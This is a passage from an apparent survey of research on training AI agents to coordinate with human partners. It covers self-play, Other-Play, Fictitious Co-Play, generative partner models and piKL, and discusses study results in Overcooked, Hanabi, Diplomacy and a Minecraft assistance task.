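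In each case, the agent that did best with clones also did best with people. Clones are therefore useful for finding a promising design, but less useful for predicting the size of the gain, which Carroll and colleagues' proxy exaggerated. These results are also little evidence that proxies can rank agents that perform similarly. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test directly how well rankings from synthetic partners predict results with people. Its planned study would have 100 participants play with four types of agent, and would compare the resulting ranking with the one from synthetic partners.

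## Training with invented partners instead of human data

Recordings of people are expensive to collect and cover only what those people happened to do. A designer can instead train many artificial partners that behave differently from one another, then train the AI to work with all of them. No human partner takes part until the finished AI is tested. This approach assumes that if the invented partners are varied enough, a real person's behavior will fall within their range.

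The AI's training then looks for the policy $\pi_R$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \hat{P}}\left[J(\pi, \pi_R)\right],$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the designer's collection of partners and $J$ is the shared return. The designer actually cares about the same average over real people. Suppose half of all people walk clockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen and half walk anticlockwise. An AI that trained only with clockwise partners will keep colliding with half of them. An AI that trained with both kinds can watch the first few steps and then follow. This works only if the collection contains the right kind of partner, and if partners reveal early enough which kind they are.

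### Private conventions and Other-Play

Self-play offers the least variety of partners, and nothing in it favours signals that a stranger would understand. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a shopper who wants strawberries but shares no language with the shop assistant. He waves his red hat, and the assistant understands. An agent trained by self-play would be just as likely to wave a red hat for blueberries as for strawberries.

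Ma and colleagues trained agents to play a guessing game. Each player holds five cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One player knows which of the other's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. With most kinds of neural network, agents from separate training runs scored close to chance together. One design, which processes each possible action together with the visible cards, produced two groups of agents. One group hinted with the card most similar to the target, as people tend to do, and the other hinted with a card that shared nothing with it. Agents from the same group coordinated almost perfectly even if they had not trained together, while agents from opposite groups scored almost nothing. Ma and colleagues report that agents with this design matched human performance when they played with people. But because the same training also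 produces agents with the opposite habit, somebody who knows what people do still has to pick an agent from the right group.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to remove all arbitrary choices from training. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. Their only assumption about the partner is that the two players cannot agree beforehand on how to break a symmetry, which is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged.

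In one example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn points only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained through self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point when paired with its own copy. Two such agents from separate training runs match only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11 points.

Other-Play changes the training objective to

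$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi)$ is the same policy with its labels shuffled. The nine levers that pay 1 point are interchangeable, so shuffling can turn a partner's "lever 3" into "lever 7". An agent that chooses among the nine with probability $q$, and otherwise pulls the tenth, can then expect at most

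$$\frac{q^2}{9} + 0.9(1-q)^2$$

points. This is 0.11 when $q = 1$ and 0.9 when $q = 0$. The agent learns to pull the lever that pays less, because it is the only one that no shuffle can move.

In Hanabi, the card colours are interchangeable in the same way. In the convention from the first section, the hint "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card was playable. Shuffling the colours during training rules out this convention, because the partner might receive "blue" instead.

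The method requires a designer to list the symmetries, but people may not treat the same things as interchangeable as the designer does. If the ten levers stood in a row, many people might pull the first one because its position stands out, even though position does not affect the rewards. Ma and colleagues also point out that Other-Play makes no use of the resemblance between a signal and its meaning, such as that between the red hat and the strawberries.

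In a small pilot study by Hu and colleagues, the Other-Play agent scored higher with people in Hanabi than a self-play agent did. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) compared the Other-Play agent with a bot that followed rules written by a programmer. Participants played with both without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based bot on nearly every question and generally had a poor opinion of the learned agent. Other-Play's training prevented conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, but it did not favour play that people find easy to follow.

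### A pool of partners at three levels of skill

Other-Play also assumes a competent partner, because its training partner is always a relabelled copy of the AI. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) presents Fictitious Co-Play, a two-stage method meant to produce an agent that can cope with different conventions and levels of skill.

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their networks, which can be enough to lead them to different conventions. Keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, the version that earned about half the final score, and the finished agent.
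2. Freeze these 96 partners, so that they no longer learn. Train a new agent as a best response to the whole pool, with partners drawn at random for each round.

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting. When a group of agents learns together, its members tend to converge on the same way of playing. The less skilled versions require no extra training, because every agent passes through those stages anyway.

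Strouse and colleagues tested the method in five Overcooked kitchens, with tomatoes instead of onions. The table gives the average number of soups per round, first with a human proxy (an agent trained to imitate recorded players), then with a varied set of unfamiliar self-play agents, and finally with untrained agents.

| Training pool | Human proxy | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
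| 32 agents, three versions of each | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, finished versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 32 agents, finished versions only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

At least with this proxy, variety in skill mattered more than additional conventions. Removing the less skilled versions from the training pool cut deliveries by more than half. An agent trained with a pool of only four agents, with three versions of each, still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, and going from 32 agents to 128 raised the figure only to 10.8.

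Strouse and colleagues found that human players spent much of each round standing still, which a fully trained self-play agent hardly ever does. An agent that has practised only with fully trained partners has therefore rarely had to work around someone who stops in its way.

The main test involved 114 people recruited online. Each played 20 one-minute rounds with a random sequence of agents, earned 10 cents for every dish served, and said which agent they preferred after every two rounds. Because each person played with every type of agent, differences in skill between people mattered less than in the study by Carroll and colleagues, where each person played with only one type.

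When paired with people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than an agent trained by self-play, agents from a population of 32 trained together, or an agent trained with a model that imitates human players ($p < 0.001$ for each). It also beat a version trained without the less skilled partners. It moved around more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests fewer blockages. It used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

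Participants also preferred it to every alternative, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the scores, because the preference over the agent trained with clones was only just significant ($p = 0.047$). Participants also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population of agents trained together ($p = 0.003$), although the two delivered about the same number of soups. As in Hanabi, people could distinguish between partners that scored equally well, and they favoured the one whose training drew more on human play.

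### How fair was the comparison with cloned partners?

The comparison that appears to favor invented partners over recorded ones used few recordings. Strouse and colleagues collected five human games per kitchen, each 1,200 timesteps long, and split them between the practice partner and the proxy, as Carroll and colleagues had done. Carroll and colleagues had started with 12 to 17 games per kitchen, about three times as many.

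The appendix makes the difference look smaller, at 12,000 timesteps per kitchen compared with 18,000, but the two figures appear to be counted differently. Five games of 1,200 timesteps add up to 12,000 only if each player's steps are counted separately, while 18,000 matches the games that Carroll and colleagues recorded only if each timestep is counted once. Counted that way, the five games total 6,000 timesteps.

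More data might not have changed the outcome, because Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in their clones' performance from that of the earlier clones. Their agents also differed from those of Carroll and colleagues in other ways, including the learning algorithm and a restricted view of the kitchen centred on the agent, which can help agents generalise. But all the agents in the 2021 study shared these features, so they do not explain why Fictitious Co-Play did best. The study supports only the narrower conclusion that a large pool of invented partners did better than a clone learned from a handful of games.

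A later study, *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested both methods with 80 people in two complicated kitchens and found the opposite ranking. In Counter Circuit, the agent trained with a clone scored 53.5 and the Fictitious Co-Play agent 26.2. In a new kitchen where players could make onion or tomato soup, the scores were 85.3 and 34.4. Fictitious Co-Play was at a disadvantage because its pool had only eight agents, again with three versions of each. In the earlier measurements with a proxy, though, reducing the pool from 32 agents to eight lowered the score by about 14%, far too little to explain a difference of half or more. Each team wrote its own versions of both methods, and this may matter as much as the source of the partners.

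### Partners who want something else

Fictitious Co-Play trains agents without recordings of human behavior, but it still requires knowing what people want. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a known, fixed reward, and that the resulting agent may be a poor partner if that reward fits badly with how people approach the task. Every agent in the pool had the same goal of delivering as many soups as possible, though they differed in how they pursued it and how well.

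Training with a clone also uses the game's reward, because the AI learns a best response to the clone. But the clone imitates what people did, whether or not it earned points. If some players enjoyed lining up plates on the counter, their clone may do so too. Agents in the Fictitious Co-Play pool would learn to do this only if it helped deliver soup.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built a kitchen that shows the problem. Players can serve soup made from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every agent in a Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup. If a human partner prefers tomatoes and puts some in the pot, the agent trained with this pool adds onions. The mixed soup matches no order, so the pair earns nothing for it.

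Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, varies what the partners want. It trains agents in pairs, where one agent maximises the game's reward $R_t$ and the other maximises a hidden reward $R_w$ that only it can see. The goal of training is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither agent can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy.

A lemma supports this approach by showing that, for any policy that depends only on the current situation, some hidden reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. Varying the hidden reward can therefore, in principle, reproduce any fixed habit a person might have. But a hidden reward of zero everywhere is enough to prove the lemma. Every policy maximises that reward, so any habit forms an equilibrium with the other player's best response to it. The same zero reward fits any behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The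 lemma therefore doesn't show how to find the rewards that produce realistic habits.

It also leaves out people who adapt. If someone starts with tomatoes but changes her mind after noticing that her partner keeps fetching onions, she isn't following a fixed rule that picks an action based on the current situation.

In practice, Yu and colleagues restrict the hidden rewards to weighted sums of events,

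$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_k(s, a_1, a_2),$$

where $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has happened, such as a player picking up an onion or serving a soup, and $w_k$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. They draw the weights at random and train a pair of agents for each draw. Many draws lead to the same behaviour, so they keep only those partners whose typical events differ most from one another. The final pool has 36 partners, half with hidden rewards and half that simply want to score. A new agent then trains with this pool.

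In the tomato kitchen, a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots scored 277.9 with the new agent and between 15.6 and 23.3 with three rival agents, including Fictitious Co-Play. But with human proxies as partners, the hidden rewards brought a clear gain in only one of three onion-only kitchens. The proxies were based on players who had little reason to do anything except make onion soup, so they barely tested the ability that the method adds.

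Sixty volunteers then played, 12 in each of five kitchens. In the first stage, they played however they liked and then ranked the agents by how helpful they had been. They clearly preferred Yu and colleagues' Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent. In the second stage, they tried to score as highly as possible. The agents did about equally well in two simple kitchens. Hidden-Utility Self-Play did better in Counter Circuit and in a kitchen with several kinds of order, where it averaged 382.5 points compared with 316.8 to 323.5 for the others. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some. With people who preferred onions, it scored 340.3, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 343.7.

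These are small groups, and the designers had chosen events that fitted the kitchens. A designer listing events for a new task must already have some idea of what people might care about there. The method therefore still relies on an assumption about people's goals, though a weaker one than assuming a single known goal.

The final agent also still maximises the game's reward, even with a partner who wants something else. It helps someone finish her tomato soup because a finished soup earns points. If she wanted to cover the counters with plates, it would learn to work around the plates. Training with partners who have hidden rewards makes the agent more tolerant of other people's goals without rewarding it for serving them. An assistance game does reward the AI for this, because the person's reward is also the AI's.

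### Partners from a generative model

However a designer builds a pool, it contains a limited number of partners, and a person may fall between them. Liang and colleagues therefore trained a model that produces a new partner for every round. They used a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each example into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the example from them. In their version, an encoder $q$ reads a game $\tau$ and summarises a player's style in 16 numbers, $z$. A decoder $p$ then predicts each of that player's actions from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

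$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term is behaviour cloning conditioned on the player's style. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the summaries close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from it should correspond to a plausible player. Each value of $z$ gives a different player, including players with styles between those in the data, whereas an ordinary clone blends everyone in its data into one policy.

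The games can come from invented agents, from people or from both. To use a few human games, Liang and colleagues start with a model trained on 100,000 games between invented agents. They run the human games through the encoder, average the resulting summaries to get $\bar{z}$, and draw training partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar{z}, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. This makes the partners more like people while keeping their variety. They also train the model a little further on the human games.

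The table gives average scores from their study with 80 people. The "entropy pool" is a variant of Fictitious Co-Play that also rewards its partners for behaving differently from each other.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Onion or tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Entropy pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
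| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the entropy pool, shifted towards people | 91.1 | 93.1 |

A generative model greatly improved on the Fictitious Co-Play pool. Its gain over the entropy pool was significant only in the second kitchen. When trained on human data alone, the model did better than a simple clone in Counter Circuit but not in the other kitchen. A few dozen recordings may be too few for a model to learn the range of human styles.

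Adding human data to invented partners raised the scores by 10 and 5 points. Based on the reported standard errors, the 10-point gain is probably real, but the 5-point gain could be chance. The combination also beat the clone decisively in Counter Circuit, but not significantly in the other kitchen ($p = 0.43$). Human data thus seems to help, but training with invented partners alone produced most of the score.

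A small amount of human data can also make an agent worse. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues' agent scored only 34 when they adjusted the entire model to the few recordings from the second kitchen, compared with 104 when they adjusted only the decoder. They attribute the low score to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the peculiarities of a few games. In simulation, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model largely fixed the problem.

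The model also cannot supply strategies that are missing entirely from the designer's pool, though it can fill the gaps between known partners. A third pool, built by a method called CoMeDi, contained no agent that used tomatoes. The agent trained with it scored 27.1 with people in the onion or tomato kitchen. Training with a generative model of the same pool raised the score only to 34.7, because the model still produced no partner that cooked tomato soup.

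### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

With all of these pools, the agent trains in the same kitchens where it will be tested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchens instead of the partner, training one agent with copies of itself across a large number of generated kitchens. The agent coordinated well with new partners, including people, although it had never trained with any other partner. A habit that suits only one layout is useless in the next, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work. This fits with Gessler and colleagues' finding that starting rounds from varied situations repaired much of the damage done by self-play.

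Training in varied kitchens still leaves some choices arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues trained a group of agents this way and put them in the same corner of Coordination Ring with an onion. Some preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others right, which starts an anticlockwise one. Both directions work in a ring, so training on varied layouts gives agents no reason to prefer one.

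*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that varies both the kitchen and the partner. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens and saved copies of their agent as it learned, to serve as partners. The method concentrates training on the combinations of kitchen and partner in which the agent has been scoring lowest. Earlier methods for competitive games choose cases with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. In the researchers' tests, choosing by low score worked better than choosing by estimated regret, even though it is a cruder guide, since some kitchens allow only a few soups however well the players work together. Their agent scored higher than three alternatives when paired with a simulated person in five unfamiliar kitchens, and they report better results with real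 people too. However, all of its training partners were earlier versions of itself, so they probably differed more in skill than in conventions.

Zhang and colleagues used partners from separate training runs, whose conventions can differ. They report that Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, but that standard networks did not perform well on the mixture. To address this, Zhang and colleagues added the prediction task mentioned in the previous section, in which the agent predicts its partner's move. Without this task, the agent's scores with unfamiliar agents were clearly lower.

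The pool had only six agents, with three versions of each. The resulting agent scored highest with people, who also rated it better at adapting to them and less frustrating than the alternatives. It had not trained in the exact kitchens where people played, though all but one of the alternatives had. When the agents were tested in 100 new kitchens, with only AI partners, the alternatives trained in a single layout failed almost completely.

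*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* takes the opposite view, that a designer can get enough variety without generating any new kitchens. It picks a situation $\tilde{s}$ from earlier play, such as a cook standing on a particular square, and penalises partners for getting close to it:

$$\tilde{R} = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - \tilde{s} \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is the situation the players reach, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Partners are still rewarded for delivering soup, but they have to find another way, perhaps by taking the longer route or using the other pot. One network learns to work around any blocked situation, so the designer does not have to train a separate agent for each. The AI trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.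 It receives the ordinary reward and is not told what is blocked.

Blocking something essential, such as the only place to pick up plates, would make a partner useless. The method therefore measures the loss in value, $\Delta V$, from each block and chooses blocks with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \Delta V}$. It raises $\beta$ from 0 to 1 during training, so all blocks are about equally likely at first and the most damaging ones become rare later.

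The paper compares this method with several others by pairing agents from separate training runs. These are average scores from four of the standard kitchens:

| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
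| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

Neither varied partners nor varied kitchens gave consistently better results here. Training in varied kitchens scored slightly higher than training with varied partners (Fictitious Co-Play) in Coordination Ring, a kitchen with a single loop, but much lower in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. It also took 100 times as many training steps. However, these scores depend heavily on the implementation. In Gessler and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents from separate runs scored 138 together in Forced Coordination, compared with 10 here.

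State blocking also did best with people. Forty participants played one-minute rounds in all five standard kitchens without knowing which agent they had. The state-blocking agents scored highest in every kitchen, collided with people least often per delivery and received the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. Their lead is harder to interpret because the settings for state blocking were tuned separately for each environment, while the rival methods followed their official implementations. The state-blocking agents were also unusually good with their own copies, scoring 246 in Counter Circuit compared with 158 for plain self-play, so some of their advantage with people may come from better cooking as well as better coordination.

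No published comparison covered here includes both state blocking and Zhang and colleagues' agent, so it is unclear which of these two newest methods works better with people. Neither the state-blocking study nor Zhang and colleagues' study tested an agent trained with a clone of human players.

The results with people also show that a more varied pool of partners does not always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each pool act in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means that they all act alike. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens where people played, their own pool was the least varied of the four they measured, at 0.25 and 0.33. The CoMeDi pool was the most varied, at 0.46 and 0.49, yet the agent trained with it scored lower with people in both kitchens than the agent trained with their pool. Invented partners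 can differ from each other in many ways that people never would, so adding variety does not necessarily make a pool more like the people the AI will meet.

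## Combining human data with goal-directed planning

A clone trained on recordings of people captures their habits but is unreliable in unfamiliar situations, while a planner can handle those situations but is far more efficient than people. Designers can combine the two, starting with the habits in the recordings and using planning to remove the most damaging mistakes.

### A clone that plans

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced the main version of this mixture, called piKL. Let $\tau(a \mid s)$ be the clone's probability for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the value of that action. piKL looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

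$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\tau(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The first term is the average value of the chosen action. The second is a penalty for departing from the clone, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so $Q(s,a) - \lambda \log(\pi/\tau)$ must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

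$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tau(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose a cook can carry an onion the long way round, worth 0, or pass it over the counter, worth 1. Recorded players mostly missed the shortcut, so the clone gives the long way a probability of 0.8 and the shortcut 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $0.8$ and $0.2e \approx 0.54$, which normalize to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the shortcut's weight rises to $0.2e^4 \approx 10.9$, making the shortcut the likely choice.

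| $\lambda$ | Long way | Over the counter | Assumption about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.20 | They act as the clone predicts, whatever it costs them |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Habit matters more than the value of the shortcut |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.93 | They usually see the better option, but habit still has some pull |
| Close to 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | They always take the best action |

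If the clone gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to noisy rationality with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. piKL therefore extends noisy rationality with a learned starting point, which can differ between situations.

This matters most for conventions. When two actions are equally valuable, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the mixture keeps the clone's proportions. If 80% of recorded players walk clockwise around a ring, the simulated partner also does so 80% of the time, even though planning alone would favor neither direction. The mixture makes mistakes that lose points less often than the clone does. If the clone has two options and 5% of the time picks the one worth 1 point less, the mixture at $\lambda = 0.25$ picks it only about 0.1% of the time.

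The same feature is a weakness when people keep making serious mistakes. A model cloned from students who always start their papers too late would also start late, but planning would remove this habit because it lowers their reward so much. The method also requires knowing what people value, and $\lambda$, like $\beta$, may not carry over to a task whose rewards are on a different scale.

Jacob and colleagues used chess and Go to test whether planning makes a model more like people or only stronger. They combined clones with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. A search that starts from the clone's probabilities behaves much like piKL, though it measures the penalty in the opposite direction, as $D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \Vert \pi)$. In the cooking example, this penalty would give 0.55 to 0.45 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.19 to 0.81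 at $\lambda = 0.25$. Jacob and colleagues report that the exact form of the penalty made little difference in their uses.

For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, the clone's top-ranked move matched the person's move 53.2% of the time, and adding search raised this to 54.3%. For players rated about 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, which fits the idea that stronger players look further ahead. For professional Go players, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains in accuracy are small, but the clones with search also won more than 85% of their games against the clones without it. Clones of strong players tend to be weaker than the players themselves, so some of the added strength makes them more realistic.

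### Diplomacy, where allies are also rivals

Jacob and colleagues developed piKL's general form for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but winning almost always requires help from others. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they can show whom they mean to support only through their moves.

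Diplomacy is therefore not a common-payoff game, and an agent can score well by outplaying people as well as by cooperating with them. It is still a useful test of assumptions about people, because an agent that misreads its neighbours' intentions loses allies.

Self-play without human data worked in two-player Diplomacy but failed in the full seven-player game. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that reached superhuman strength with two players, where the minimax guarantee applies. With seven players, DORA learned to play in a radically different way from agents based on human data. A single human-data agent lost badly against six copies of DORA. But a single DORA among human-data agents did no better than average, because its skill depended on other players sharing its conventions.

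Starting from a clone does not prevent this. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports that agents which began with human play, but trained without a penalty for leaving it, drifted away from it as training went on. Its own agent, Diplodocus, keeps the penalty throughout. It also allows for differences between people by replacing the single $\lambda$ with a range:

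1. On each turn, the planner considers up to 30 likely moves for each player and repeatedly draws a $\lambda$ for everyone, usually from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. A high value stands for someone who follows habit, a low one for someone close to optimal.
2. It adjusts the players' policies to one another until they are roughly in equilibrium, given those penalties.
3. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so it plays close to a best response to the others.

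The value of a position here is the player's expected share of the final score, between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a move that raises this share by ten percentage points becomes $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to the alternatives. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, the same gain outweighs any habit. The designer can therefore assume that people act partly out of habit without making the AI do the same.

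The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and nobody knew which player was the AI. The researchers ranked the 43 participants who played at least five games by Elo rating, which corrects for the strength of opponents.

| Agent | What it expects of other players | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human habits with varying amounts of planning | 27% | 1 |
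| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but with some near-optimal players in training | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | A clone of human players | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Copies of itself | 13% | 32 |

An average player scores about 14%, so DORA was about average when playing with people. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is far too large to be chance, but each score has a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot, a best response to a clone, could be. The contractor running the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. The tournament strongly supports using human data, but only weakly supports adding planning to the model of people.

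Games among AI agents provide better evidence for the planning. In these games, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point. The researchers attribute the gap to people making fewer gross blunders than their clones do. A best response to a clone learns to rely on blunders that real opponents do not make.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also found support for this approach in Hanabi, a fully cooperative game. They used regularised search to build a better model of people, trained a human-like best response to that model, and searched again during play to handle unfamiliar situations. Their agent outperformed expert players when each teamed up with a varied group of people. It also did better than a plain best response to a behaviour-cloned model of people when experts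 played repeatedly with both agents.

### Eight partner models for a Minecraft assistant

In all these games, the AI knows the scoring rules. Laidlaw and colleagues compared partner models directly in a Minecraft building task where the assistant does not know the goal. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one usually subtracts 1 point. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant cannot check each one in turn.

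The human data came from five people and 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of the person, all of which know the goal:

- two that maximise reward, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero;
- three clones, trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both;
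- three piKL models, which add tree search to each of those clones.

They measured how well each model predicted recorded actions and how much of a house it built alone. Prediction error is the cross-entropy loss described in the section on recordings, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
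| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
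| Real people | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the best clone typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action a person took. The corresponding piKL model assigned 14%, and PPO about 1 in 200,000. With more than 20,000 conceivable actions, PPO predicted people worse than a model that assigns every action equal probability. Laidlaw and colleagues had trained PPO to keep some randomness, to approximate noisy rationality, but it probably still settled on a few efficient building orders, while people use many others.

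The clones, by contrast, predict single actions best but build about half as much as people do in ten minutes, because their small errors compound. piKL predicts slightly less accurately than the clones but builds at close to a human pace.

Part of that match comes from tuning. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three strengths of the pull towards the clone. The weakest made the model build too fast in the early stages, with an error of 2.28. The strongest reduced the error to 1.91, but that model had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes. They chose the middle setting because it balanced the two measures. The match is therefore evidence that one setting can fit both measures, but not that piKL can predict human building speed without tuning.

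The piKL model of the person also includes an assumption about the assistant, because it plans ahead as if the other player will do nothing. This may be why its error rises from 1.98 to 2.20 when the real person had a helper, while the error of the clone it is based on rises only from 1.89 to 1.99.

Before choosing a model, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight and paired it with all eight, to test whether it could work with builders it had not trained with. Overall, the assistants trained with piKL models produced the most complete houses with the least work by the simulated person, and those trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model trained on both kinds of session for the rest of their experiments.

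### What the assistant achieved

A good partner model was not enough to produce a useful assistant. An assistant trained with PPO against a clone built between 0% and 7% of the house. If the assistant assigns probability $p$ to a block belonging somewhere, placing it there earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, which is negative when $p < 0.5$. Early in training most of its guesses are wrong, so it learns not to place blocks before it learns to recognise what the person is building.

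AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network reads the history of both players' actions and predicts which block belongs at each location, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's actions are promising, and how many points are still to come. A tree search then uses these predictions to compare plans. The network learns to make them from thousands of simulated games in which the true house is known afterwards. It approximates the result of the first section's update by Bayes' rule, which would need a probability for every possible house.

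When the chosen piKL model played the person, the simulated pair finished 92.6% of the house, and the assistant built 26% of it. The simulated person needed 179 placing and breaking actions, compared with 245 when building alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with two assistants that learned by imitation. The first predicted what a builder would do next without seeing the plan, much as an autocomplete tool does for code, and built 2.3% of the house. The second was a copy of the first, trained further on the recordings of the experienced helper, and it built 2.9%. They tried 540 combinations of settings for the second assistant, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. But it had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, and a larger collection might have made it much better.

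Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They were told nothing about the assistants. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the human expert at 4.0, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7. The 90% confidence intervals extend at most half a point either way, so the participants found AssistanceZero clearly more helpful than the imitation-trained assistant.

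People also needed significantly fewer placing and breaking actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a mixed partner model can support help with an unknown goal. However, the study does not isolate piKL's contribution, because people never played with an assistant trained on a plain clone or a reward-maximising model, and that comparison exists only in simulation. Participants could also see a complete plan as a transparent blueprint, and someone still deciding what to build would be harder to help. The houses came from the same collection as those used in training.

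### Half an hour of human driving

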